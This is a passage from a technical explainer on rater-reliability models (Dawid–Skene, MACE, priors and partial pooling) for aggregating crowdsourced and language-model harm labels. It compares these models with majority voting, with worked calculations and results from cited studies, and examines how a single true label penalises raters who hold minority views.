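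With only one number per rater, this simpler model can't describe the fifth dentist, or a nervous rater who flags everything doubtful. Spreading a rater's errors evenly across the wrong labels can also lose information when there are several labels. The anaesthetists' most common mistakes, for example, were one point away on the scale. Pullin and colleagues compared the full model with a version that has a separate accuracy for each true label but still spreads the errors evenly. They write that the simpler version fits slightly better, but by their own figures it predicted held-out data worse, by an estimated 11.7 on a log scale (standard error 3.2).

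### Bad starting points and swapped labels

In their abstract, Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way of finding the best estimates. It is sure only in the sense that its steps never lower the likelihood. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the likelihood can have several peaks. EM may reach a different peak depending on where it starts, and that peak may not be the highest.

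The algorithm gets stuck at a saddle point if every item starts with a 50% probability of being harmful. The first M-step then estimates that each rater says "harmful" equally often on harmful and safe items. Under those estimates the votes carry no information, so the E-step returns 50% for every item again. Starting from vote shares or majority labels avoids this, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* breaks ties in the starting vote at random.

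The model can also swap the labels. In the agreement calculation, (2p_A − 1)² = 0.64 has a second solution, p_A = 0.1, which makes B's accuracy 0.2 and C's 0.3. This solution fits the agreement rates equally well, because raters who are usually right produce the same votes as raters who are usually wrong if the true "harmful" and "safe" labels are also swapped. The full model has the same symmetry. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the votes alone, and so has to assume that raters are better than chance.

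Starting from a majority vote builds in that assumption. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining language models' judgments, instead starts its version of the algorithm with accuracies chosen at random from the upper half of the range. Zhang and colleagues need a fairly mild form of the assumption. They divide the raters into three groups and require the correct label to be more likely than any particular wrong one on average within each group, so some individual raters can be bad.

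Their method for finding a good starting point extends the three-rater calculation. It averages the labels within each of three groups of raters, uses how the averages vary together to solve for each group's typical confusion matrix, and then uses those to calculate each rater's matrix. EM starts from these estimates, and under the paper's assumptions, even one round brings the error close to the theoretical minimum. Majority vote remains the more common starting point, and *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes that it takes less computation than spectral methods like this one.

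### Too few items, too few raters

Better starting points don't help when the table holds too little information. If a rater has labelled 50 items and 10% are harmful, the sensitivity estimate rests on five items. A rater whose real sensitivity is 0.8 has a 33% chance of labelling all five as harmful, and the estimate would then be 1.0 even if the true labels were known.

Estimating a rater's sensitivity as exactly 1 can cause large errors even if the true value is only slightly lower. The E-step multiplies probabilities, and this estimate gives the rater zero probability of calling a harmful item safe. One "safe" from this rater therefore sets an item's probability of harm to zero, whatever the other raters answered. Later rounds can't undo this, because the M-step no longer counts the item as harmful when it re-estimates the rater's sensitivity, so the estimate stays at 1.

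*Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (Zhao, Boyett and colleagues, 2011) criticised Dawid and Skene's results for the anaesthetists' data because nearly all the patients' category probabilities were 0 or 1, despite plenty of disagreement among the anaesthetists. Patient 36, for example, had four ratings of 3 and three of 4, and the 1979 analysis put the patient in category 4 with certainty. But only one patient in the dataset was rated 4 by every anaesthetist, so there was almost no evidence of how any of them rates category 4 patients.

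Zhao and colleagues blame the false certainty in Dawid and Skene's results on the model's prevalences, which they consider redundant. Their version drops the prevalences as separate parameters and gives patient 36 a 73% chance of being in category 3. It also gives patient 3 equal chances of being in categories 1 and 2, whereas Dawid and Skene were certain of category 2. But Pullin and colleagues keep the prevalences and still get about 40% for category 1 and 60% for category 2 for patient 3. They also find category 3 the most probable for patient 36, but list that patient among the five most uncertain. This suggests that the false certainty came mostly from treating estimates based on 45 patients as if they were exact.

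More labels make the problem worse. On a five-point scale, a confusion matrix has 25 cells. Five raters who each label 50 items supply 250 ratings to fill 125 cells, and most of the ratings will fall into a few of them. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured what this does to panels of five language models that scored summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, so higher is better:

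| Benchmark (full size) | Plain mean, all items | Dawid–Skene, all items | Plain mean, 50 items | Dawid–Skene, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (1,600) | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Topical-Chat (360) | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.678 |
| WMT22 (19,725) | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.402 | 0.399 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene keeps less than half of its lead over the mean on Topical-Chat, very little on SummEval and none on WMT22. When Ahn drew 30 other panels at random, Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean on all three benchmarks with 50 items. Ahn proposes a competing method, which came out ahead, but this doesn't affect the comparison between Dawid–Skene and the mean. The competing method describes each model with five numbers, made up of one reliability parameter and a set of cut-offs on the rating scale, while Dawid–Skene uses a table of 25 cells.

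Two raters are too few for the full model, however many items they label. Their answers can form four patterns, which gives three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater), so many different sets of values fit equally well. Three raters produce seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Datasets with three labels per item are therefore near the minimum, although they provide more comparisons when raters label many items alongside changing partners.

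### Priors and partial pooling

A prior is a statement about plausible values that the analyst adds before seeing the data. For confusion matrices, the easiest way to think of it is as imaginary items that each rater has already labelled. Pullin and colleagues use the equivalent of eight imaginary items per true label by default, with 60% of them labelled correctly. A rater who catches four harmful items out of four then gets a sensitivity of (4 + 4.8)/(4 + 8), or 0.73, instead of 1. After 400 out of 400, the estimate is 0.99. The prior matters a good deal for newcomers and hardly at all for people with long records. (The correspondence is only approximate when the true labels are hidden.)

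The choice of prior is partly subjective. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, suggests values that, with two labels, amount to adding six imaginary items, five of them labelled correctly. The rater with four out of four correct would then have an estimated accuracy of 0.90. Either prior also makes the swapped solution less likely, since both put more weight on accuracies above chance.

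Pullin and colleagues average over many plausible sets of error rates instead of picking the best one. When they used only the best set, with the same priors, the results were again closer to 0 and 1. They recommend averaging for most datasets, but suggest using the best set for very large ones where averaging would take too long.

Partial pooling takes the prior from the other raters. The model assumes that the raters' confusion matrices vary around a group average, and estimates both the average and the variation from the data. It then pulls each rater's estimates towards the average, more strongly if the rater has labelled few items or if the raters seem similar. For example, if the group's accuracy is 80% and the average counts as much as 20 labelled items, a rater who was right on two items out of four moves from 50% to 75%, while one who was right on 100 out of 200 moves only to 53%.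 The second estimate moves less because 200 items make it almost certain that the rater really is less accurate than the group, whereas the first rater may just have been unlucky.

Pullin and colleagues describe partial pooling as a compromise between estimating every rater's matrix separately and giving all raters one shared matrix. They cite simulations and examples by Paun and colleagues (2018) in which partial pooling generally improved predictions over the original model. It seems well suited to crowdsourced harm labels, where a few people often label most of the items and many others label only a handful. The drawback is that an unusual rater with few labels will look ordinary until they label more items.

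Known answers can also make the estimates more stable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two raters, both language models, and used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting prevalences and confusion matrices. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, fixed the labels of items in a trusted subset so that EM could not change them. It also gave its in-house experts, who had no track record, the equivalent of 50 imaginary correct answers. This makes sense if the experts are good, but their estimated reliability then depends largely on the researchers' trust in them rather than on the votes.

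### What "reliable" means without an answer key

Without such additions, the calculation uses no known correct answers. The M-step compares each rater's answers with the current label probabilities, which are derived from the raters' own votes. A high estimated accuracy therefore means that a rater's answers are consistent with the consensus the model has inferred. Those answers are usually correct, provided that most raters are trying to answer the same question and make their mistakes independently.

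When raters' errors aren't independent, the model can rank less accurate raters above more accurate ones. For example, if A has a true accuracy of 0.9, B has 0.7, and C copies all of B's answers, then A agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, while B and C always agree. From these rates, the one-coin formula estimates an accuracy of 1.0 for B and C but 0.66 for A, the best rater of the three. More items would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them. Copying is an extreme case, but errors that raters share for other reasons will push the estimates in the same direction.

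The dentists' results depend on the same kind of inference. The model gives the fifth dentist a high estimated error rate on healthy teeth because the other four so often saw nothing where the fifth saw a cavity. No one examined the teeth for this analysis, so a dentist who could spot early decay that four colleagues tended to miss might get a similar estimate.

Early statisticians working on these problems used the word "true" carefully. It appears in quotation marks in Dawid and Skene's abstract and in that of *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which Skene co-wrote. Ten anaesthetists judged from data on 200 patients whether each was fit for a planned operation. Wilson and colleagues estimated a "true" category for every patient, but they also looked for clusters of anaesthetists who agreed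 well with one another. Such clusters may mean that some doctors are more careful than others, or that they have different ideas of how fit a patient needs to be. In the second case, the model will still produce a single consensus and use it to estimate each doctor's confusion matrix, even though no such consensus exists.

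## How MACE detects spam, and what reliability models gain where answers are known

A confusion matrix can describe almost any pattern of rater errors. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) uses a cruder model, in which a rater either gives the right answer or isn't trying. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers there maximised their pay by answering quickly without considering the question. They either chose the same label every time, often the first on the list, or picked labels at random.

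### Trying or spamming

Under MACE, each label comes about as follows:

1. The item has a true label, and all labels are equally likely.
2. Each rater who sees the item either tries or spams. The probability of trying is θ, the rater's competence.
3. A rater who tries gives the true label. A rater who spams answers from a fixed habit, written ξ, such as "safe" 90% of the time and "harmful" 10%.

An annotator can try on some items and spam on others. When spamming, they pick labels by a habit that doesn't depend on the item, so they are right only by luck.

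In MACE, annotators who try always answer correctly, so a careful annotator's mistake counts as spamming on that item. Hovy and colleagues concede that this doesn't match reality. They kept the model simple because a model with many parameters can fit coincidences in the data when there are no known answers to correct it.

In an example with three raters, rater 1 has a competence of 0.9 and chooses each label equally often when spamming. Raters 2 and 3 each have a competence of 0.2 and answer "safe" 90% of the time when spamming. Rater 1 calls an item harmful, and the other two call it safe.

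| Rater and answer | Probability if the item is harmful | Probability if the item is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, "harmful" | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Rater 2, "safe" | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 |
| Rater 3, "safe" | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Each true label has a prior probability of one half, so the weights are:

- weight for harmful: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.2462
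- weight for safe: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.0212

The probability of harm is 0.2462/(0.2462 + 0.0212), or 0.92, although the majority voted "safe".

The result depends on the raters' habits as well as their competence. A "safe" from rater 2 divides the odds of harm by only 0.92/0.72, or 1.3, because rater 2 usually says "safe" even when the item is harmful. A "harmful" from rater 2 would multiply the odds by 0.28/0.08, or 3.5. If all three votes were reversed, the probability that the item is safe would be only 0.61.

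### Fitting the model

Hovy and colleagues first fitted MACE with EM. The E-step computes the probability of each true label, as above, and the probability that each rater was trying. Rater 1 answered "harmful", so could only have been trying if the item is harmful, which has a probability of 0.92. On harmful items, 0.90/0.95 of rater 1's "harmful" answers come from trying, and the rest from spamming that happens to match the true label. Multiplying 0.92 by 0.90/0.95 gives a probability of 0.87 that rater 1 was trying. Rater 2 could only have been trying if the item is safe, and the same calculation gives 0.02.

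In the M-step, a rater's new competence is the average of these probabilities over the items the rater labelled. The answers that probably came from spamming determine the rater's new habit. EM can end at different peaks of the likelihood, so the researchers ran it from 100 random starting points, for 50 rounds each, and kept the run with the highest likelihood.

They then added a prior for competence, a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, which favours values near 0 and 1. It puts 41% of its weight below 0.1 or above 0.9, where a uniform prior would put 20%. This reflects the idea that almost everyone either tries or doesn't care. They also added a prior for spamming habits, meaning which labels a rater picks when spamming. It works roughly like ten imaginary spammed answers for each label, so a rater must give a fair number of suspicious answers before the model treats their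 spam as one-sided.

Hovy and colleagues fitted this version with variational Bayes. Like EM, it alternates between two steps, but it keeps an approximate distribution over each rater's competence and habit instead of a single best value.

They tested both versions on three Mechanical Turk datasets for which experts had supplied the answers. Raters judged whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment; 800 items, 164 raters), the order of events (temporal relations; 462 items, 76 raters), and which meaning of a word a text uses (word senses; 177 items, 34 raters). Each item had ten labels.

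Estimated competence correlated well with the share of items each rater got right. For textual entailment, the correlation was 0.87 with EM and 0.91 with the priors, and for temporal relations it was 0.88 and 0.90. The priors mattered most for word senses, where they raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.90. Nearly all raters were right nearly all the time on that task, which left few errors to learn from. Each rater's average agreement with the others, a simpler measure, gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.81.

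### Leaving uncertain items blank

MACE can also withhold labels. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of an item's label probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally probable and zero when one is certain. With two labels, an item at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and the item at 92% in the example has 0.4 bits. The user chooses what fraction of items to keep, and MACE leaves the most uncertain items blank.

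On textual entailment, MACE labeled 93% of all items correctly. Keeping only the most certain 90% raised this to 96% for the version with priors, and keeping 75% raised it to 98%. These percentages imply that about 56 of the original 800 labels were wrong, compared with about 29 of the 720 kept at the 90% level, so roughly a third of the 80 withheld labels were wrong. The withheld items are therefore good ones for an expert to review. In tests by Hovy and colleagues, requiring a larger majority, such as eight votes out of ten, also improved accuracy, but it helped less and left more items unlabeled.

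### Competence, sensitivity and specificity

With two labels, MACE and Dawid–Skene are closer than they look. MACE's formulas for sensitivity and specificity are:

sensitivity = θ + (1−θ) × ξ(harmful)

specificity = θ + (1−θ) × ξ(safe)

The two habit probabilities add up to 1, so adding the lines gives 2θ + (1−θ), or 1 + θ. Therefore:

θ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In MACE, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, like the one in the earlier confusion matrix, has a competence of 0.55 and answers "safe" 89% of the time when spamming. Swapping the sensitivity and specificity leaves the competence at 0.55, but the rater then answers "harmful" 89% of the time when spamming. MACE and the confusion matrix each describe a rater with two numbers, and each answer has the same probability under both. Under MACE, the first rater spams on 45% of items, but the same labels could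 come from a rater who reads every item closely and has a high bar for calling something harmful.

MACE can't describe a rater whose sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, because the rater's competence, θ, would have to be negative. It therefore can't use consistently wrong answers as evidence, whereas Dawid–Skene can. The same constraint rules out the solution in which "harmful" and "safe" are swapped, because every useful rater would then need a negative θ.

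The priors differ too. A conscientious rater who is right 75% of the time on both labels has a competence of 0.5, and MACE's usual prior puts only 13% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The prior pulls the estimate for a rater with few labels towards "honest" or "spammer", though a long record will outweigh it.

The prevalence of harmful items can matter more. Dawid–Skene estimates it, while the original MACE assumes all labels are equally common. If only 10% of items were harmful, the probability of harm in the three-rater example would fall from 0.92 to 0.56.

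With more than two labels, Dawid–Skene can represent more patterns of rater error than MACE. For K labels, MACE has K free parameters per rater, one for competence and K−1 for the habit. Dawid–Skene has K(K−1), because each of the K rows of the confusion matrix has K−1 free entries. With five labels, that is 5 parameters per rater for MACE and 20 for Dawid–Skene.

Dawid–Skene's extra parameters allow for confusions between particular labels. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues fitted both models to labels from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases in a text. They reduced the answers to four labels: a phrase can introduce something new, refer back to something old, state a property, or refer to nothing. One good player often mistook properties for new things. Dawid–Skene estimated the probability of this mistake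 at 0.21, and the probability of wrongly answering "new" for the other two labels at 0.06 and 0.07. MACE estimated that the player guessed with probability 0.08 (a competence of 0.92) and answered "new" in 52% of guesses. It therefore gave all three mistakes the same probability, 0.08 × 0.52, or about 0.04.

Both models gave little or no weight to "new" answers from a player who had confessed to spamming. MACE gave the player a competence of 0. Dawid–Skene estimated that the player answered "new" at least 92% of the time whatever the true label was. A "new" from this player therefore multiplies the weight of every possible label by nearly the same amount and has almost no effect on the result. Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect spammers, because "new" is usually the right answer in this kind of data. The seven confessed spammers had a median accuracy of 0.55, and some honest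 players did little better.

### Accuracy against answer keys

On the three Mechanical Turk tasks, MACE scored 0.93 against 0.90 for majority voting on textual entailment, or about 24 more correct labels out of 800. On temporal relations it scored 0.94 against 0.93, or about five more out of 462, and on word senses both methods scored 0.99. A gain of five labels is weak evidence, and part of it could come from how a project breaks ties, since some items will tie with ten votes and two labels.

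Paun and colleagues ran six models on the same three tasks and on Phrase Detectives. The models range from one confusion matrix shared by everyone to a separate ability for each rater combined with a difficulty for each item. These are the shares of items with the correct label:

| Method | Textual entailment | Temporal relations | Word senses | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
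| One shared confusion matrix | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | – |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Dawid–Skene with partial pooling | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | – |

The Phrase Detectives data were too sparse for the models with item difficulties. On temporal relations, majority voting did as well as every other method in this comparison.

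Where there is a gain, it comes from telling raters apart. The shared confusion matrix and the model with only item difficulties did slightly worse than majority voting on textual entailment, despite all their machinery. The models that describe individual raters were two or three points ahead. (For Dawid–Skene, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.)

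On Phrase Detectives, the gain was largest for rare labels. On average across the four labels, majority voting recovered 63% of the items that truly had a given label, and Dawid–Skene recovered 87%. Careless players mostly answered "new", so they outvoted better players on items where "new" was wrong. If careless raters click "safe" in a harm dataset, majority voting could miss harmful items in the same way, even if its overall accuracy is high.

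MACE and Dawid–Skene performed equally well on the tasks with two labels, as the identity would suggest. With four labels and an average of 147 items per player, Dawid–Skene was somewhat better at recognising each label, with an F-measure of 0.87 against 0.83 for MACE. The F-measure combines the share of items recovered with the share of assigned labels that are right. Dawid–Skene's extra parameters were a disadvantage on the small word-sense task, which has three labels. When Paun and colleagues held back some of the answers and used each model to predict them, Dawid–Skene's predictions were the worst of the six, though its aggregated labels were as accurate as any.

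Partial pooling did well on the Mechanical Turk tasks but scored only 0.89 on Phrase Detectives, where a few very good players made most of the judgments and many weaker players made the rest. Partial pooling uses a single group average, which suits one population of raters better than two. Crowdsourced harm labels often come from a similarly uneven workforce, which is a reason for caution about using partial pooling on them.

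A more recent paper, *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), uses six datasets with expert answers to compare majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and several models from educational testing theory. In the simplest of these testing models, the chance of a correct answer depends on the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty. Some versions add a table for each rater of how often they confuse one label with another.

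Models from the testing family gave the best labels on four of the six datasets, but their lead over the next-best method was small. The versions that model confusions were the most consistent across datasets. These versions and Dawid–Skene did especially well on photographs of similar-looking animals, where people tend to mix up particular pairs of species. Wullschleger and colleagues conclude that their models are stable but not necessarily the best choice for a given dataset.

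### Why majority voting is hard to beat

Ties like those on temporal relations and word senses are easier to understand with a result from Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*. They compared majority voting with the best possible method, one that knows the raters' true error rates and the prevalence of each label. Suppose that all raters are equally accurate, that they do better than chance, and that they are as good on harmful items as on safe ones. A majority vote of an odd number of raters then gives the best possible label on every item if:

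error rate < share of harmful items < 1 − error rate

Outside that range, it doesn't. If raters are 80% accurate, for example, no method can improve on majority voting when between 20% and 80% of the items are harmful. If only 10% are harmful, the raters have to be more than 90% accurate for this to hold.

Purificato and colleagues also simulated data outside the safe range. In one of their cases, translated into harm labels, 10% of items are harmful and each item has three raters, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The best rule is to call an item harmful only if all three raters do, which is right 91.5% of the time. Majority voting and MACE both scored 67.8%, and Dawid–Skene scored 83.1%.

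MACE's even prior can explain that last figure. Harmful items are rare in the simulation, so the raters' answers are only weakly correlated. A model that assumes half the items are harmful must attribute the weak correlation to low competence. Under that assumption, matching the observed frequency of "harmful" answers and the rate of agreement gives a competence of 0.3 instead of the true 0.5, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. With those values, the model picks the majority answer in every two-to-one split. Many harm datasets also have far fewer harmful items than safe ones, so a realistic prior would make more sense for them than an even one.

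In the paper's tests on real data, Dawid–Skene and MACE did about as well as guessing. Both scored 0.50 on film reviews with two equally common labels and 0.10 on ten music genres of roughly equal size, while majority voting scored 0.89 and 0.71. Purificato and colleagues suggest that MACE's assumptions may not fit the raters, but it seems more likely that the software failed to fit the models or mixed up the labels, because a model that started from the majority vote and then stopped would have matched majority voting's scores.

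A simpler method in the same comparison, which alternates between weighted voting and re-estimating the raters' accuracies, scored 0.90 on the film reviews and 0.80 on the music. The nine-point gain on music fits with how much those raters differed in accuracy. Wullschleger and colleagues, who used the same labels, report that the music raters' average accuracy was 73%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The majority vote was right on only 70% of items, below that average. The average gives each rater equal weight regardless of how many items they labelled, so the busiest raters may have been among the less accurate ones.

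### A few experts in a crowd of guessers

One case Gao and Zhou constructed shows how large the gain can be in principle. In it, a few experts are always right, but the guessers in the crowd often outvote them.

Yet the experts are easy to find, because any two of them agree on every item, while every other pair of raters agrees about half the time. The one-coin formula turns these rates into an accuracy of 1 for the experts and 0.5 for everyone else, so only the experts' votes count. Gao and Zhou prove that the error rate of Dawid–Skene falls exponentially as the number of experts grows, even if their share of the crowd shrinks. Their proof requires every rater to label every item and far more items than raters. For 100 raters, the stated condition requires more than 100,000 items. Far fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

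Hovy and colleagues simulated 100 items and 20 raters, with ten labels per item. From zero to ten of the raters were good, meaning they were right 95% of the time, and the rest were spammers. MACE needed fewer good raters than majority voting to reach high accuracy. It worked better against random spammers than against those who always chose the first label, presumably because the latter agree with one another. When most raters were spammers, the version with priors did worse than plain EM.

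MACE was less successful as a filter on the DICES conversations, as described earlier.

How a method turns reliability into weights also matters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a rule from a working system for classifying goods. Each rater's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when the rater agrees with the weighted vote, falls by 0.1 when they disagree, and stays between 0 and 2. With simulated raters, this rule barely improved on majority voting, while Dawid–Skene recovered the labels markedly better. The weight of anyone who agrees with the weighted vote more than half the time drifts up to 2, so raters with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9 tend to end up with the same weight, although their log-odds weights would be 0.41 and 2.20.

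### Raters who know different things

Gao and Zhou credit Nihar Shah with the opposite case, in which majority voting does better. It is the earlier example of a medical group and a slang group, each 80% accurate on its own kind of item and guessing on the other. Only about √m of the m items are of the rarer kind, so a set of 10,000 would have about 100 slang items.

Gao and Zhou prove that Dawid–Skene then has at least a 30% chance of an error rate of 1/(8√m) or more. For 10,000 items, that is 12 or 13 wrong labels, a small fraction of all items but an eighth of the slang items. Adding raters doesn't remove these errors, but it keeps lowering the error rate of majority voting.

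The result applies to large crowds, and small panels behave differently. Suppose 1% of items are slang and the rest are medical, and the model has learned to rely almost entirely on the medical group. With five raters from each group, majority voting is right on 84% of each kind of item. The model is right on 94% of the medical items and 50% of the slang items, or nearly 94% overall. With 50 raters from each group, majority voting is wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand, while the model is wrong on about five in a thousand, nearly all of them slang.

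With panels of the usual size, the model would therefore have the higher overall accuracy but do no better than chance on the rare items. An answer key drawn at random from the whole dataset would hardly show the problem, since only one in a hundred of its items would be slang. For harm labels, the rare items might matter more. A project that can tell the kinds of items apart in advance could fit a separate model to each, if it has enough rare items. Gao and Zhou suggest estimating each rater's area of expertise as another hidden variable, but leave open whether this method would have any guarantee.

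Reliability models can also do worse than majority voting when raters share their mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested aggregation methods on AI agents' responses to questions with known answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, majority voting scored 0.624 and Dawid–Skene scored 0.500. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the scores were 0.650 and 0.551. Both differences were statistically significant. On two other benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same.

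The paper's own method, which corrects for dependence between agents, reached 0.713 to 0.751 on MMLU but did no better than majority voting on TruthfulQA. Shared mistakes may therefore not be the whole explanation, or the correction may not capture them. Using some known answers to pick the best agent, and then following that agent alone, beat all the aggregation methods on both benchmarks, with 0.823 on MMLU and 0.801 on TruthfulQA.

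## What a single true label does to contested harm judgments

When attentive raters disagree over values, Dawid–Skene and MACE still estimate an accuracy or competence for each one. An invented example illustrates what these estimates mean. Its raters are all attentive and fall into two groups of unequal size. The smaller group is strict about diets and relaxed about pranks, as Rater D may have been. The groups agree on 80% of items and hold opposite views on the other 20%, where the smaller group is stricter about half the time. Each rater applies their own group's standard correctly 95% of the time.

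### Three assumptions that fail

Reliability models assume that each item has exactly one true label. Ibrahim and colleagues concede in their tutorial that some questions have no objective answer, and give sentiment and art as examples. Hate speech may be another, since *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) traces some of the disagreement about it to raters' value systems. In the invented pool, each contested item has two correct labels, one for each standard, but the model has room for only one. If it takes the larger group's view as the truth, raters in the smaller group appear to be right on 95% of the uncontested items and 5% of the contested ones:

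0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

Raters in the larger group still appear 95% accurate, although both groups are equally careful. MACE would estimate a competence of 0.90 for the larger group and 0.54 for the smaller one, so attentive raters in the smaller group would seem to be spamming on almost half of the items.

The models also assume that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Two raters from the smaller group each miss the larger group's label 23% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it on about 5% of items, but both miss it on 18% because they share a standard. The correlation between their errors is 0.73. Averaging over the whole pool would hide this, because if the smaller group makes up 30% of the raters, the average correlation across all pairs is only about 0.07.

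Finally, the models assume that a rater's error rates depend only on the item's true label. By the larger group's standard, a rater from the smaller group is wrong on 5% of uncontested items and 95% of contested ones. The model uses 23% for both, which is much too high for uncontested items and much too low for contested ones.

### How the weights reverse a vote

In a log-odds vote, a rater with 77% accuracy has a weight of 1.21 and a rater with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.94. If three raters from the smaller group (77%) and two from the larger group (95%) judge a contested item, and all apply their own group's standard, majority voting picks the smaller group's label, three to two. The weighted vote picks the larger group's label, 5.89 to 3.62, and the model gives that label a probability of 91%.

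EM can produce this result without any information about the groups. Suppose again that the smaller group makes up 30% of the pool, that five randomly chosen raters judge each item, and that EM starts from majority labels. Raters in the smaller group match those labels 84% of the time, and raters in the larger group 94%. The resulting weights are 1.67 and 2.67, so two raters from the larger group already outweigh three from the smaller group, by 5.34 to 5.02, which reverses the three-to-two vote. The reversed labels then lower the smaller group's estimated accuracy further, towards 77%.

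With five raters drawn from this pool, majority voting returns the smaller group's label on 19% of contested items. The weighted vote, with weights of 1.21 and 2.94, does so on about 5%. A project that wants to know what most of its raters think could reasonably see this as an improvement, because the smaller group's extra wins under majority voting depend on which raters happen to be drawn. But the model treats a difference in standards as a difference in accuracy, and a project might drop or retrain careful raters as a result.

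The lower weight also applies to items that both groups agree about. On a panel with two raters from the smaller group and one from the larger, the single rater's weight of 2.94 exceeds the other two's combined 2.42. The model's label therefore always matches that rater's, and it is right on 95% of uncontested items, compared with 99% for a majority vote of the same three people.

How bad the smaller group looks depends on how many contested items the project happens to collect:

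| Share of items contested | Smaller group's apparent accuracy | Weight of a vote | Votes needed to outweigh one from the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.905 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

The same raters, working equally carefully, would get much lower weights in a dataset of borderline cases than in one of mostly obvious cases. A low estimated accuracy may therefore reflect the choice of items as much as the rater.

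In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested several methods on simulated data of this kind. They created 150 raters, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of contested items from none to all, and the average rate of random answers from 0 to 25%. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other reliability models recovered the larger group's view accurately throughout, but recovered the smaller group's view less often as the share of contested items grew. Much of this decline is unavoidable, because one label can't match two opposite views.

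In the simulation, MACE's estimates of raters' competence also had a correlation of 0.58 with their real competence, compared with 0.81 for a model that gives each group its own true label. Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in these correlations. The smaller group could still be penalized, because lowering all its members' competence estimates by the same amount would leave the correlation within the group unchanged.

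Errors in the aggregated labels cluster by subject. In the invented pool, labels that follow the larger group's standard match the smaller group's on 80% of items, and every mismatch is on a subject such as diets or pranks. Citing earlier work, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even language-model labels with 95% accuracy can bias a study's results if the errors are related to the variables under study. Errors on diet items could likewise bias a comparison of how many harmful answers two chatbots give about dieting.

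### A rater who is only more cautious

Disagreement can also run in one direction. Suppose that a cautious rater catches 95% of what the consensus calls harmful, as most raters do, but also flags 30% of what the consensus calls safe. This rater has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, while a consensus rater has 0.95 for both. Their answers change the odds of harm as follows:

| Rater | "Harmful" multiplies the odds by | "Safe" divides the odds by |
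|---|---|---|
| Consensus rater | 0.95/0.05 = 19 | 0.95/0.05 = 19 |
| Cautious rater | 0.95/0.30 = 3.2 | 0.70/0.05 = 14 |

Dawid–Skene therefore discounts the cautious rater's "harmful" labels heavily and their "safe" labels only slightly. If harmful and safe items are equally common, three cautious raters have to call an item harmful to outweigh one consensus rater who calls it safe.

That is sensible if the extra flags are false alarms. But the cautious rater may notice something the others miss, such as a coded insult, or may belong to the group it targets. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a paper on modelling disagreement in subjective tasks, cautions that only some dissent comes from people who are better informed or have a particular stake in the question. The rater's confusion matrix is the same whether the extra flags are false alarms or reflect that kind of dissent.

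MACE estimates that the cautious rater has a competence of 0.65 (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) and answers "harmful" 86% of the time when spamming. It treats all the rater's extra flags as spam, along with about a third of the flags that the consensus agrees with. A project that dropped raters with a competence below 0.7 would lose this rater and keep the consensus raters, who score 0.90.

### When a small group sets the standard

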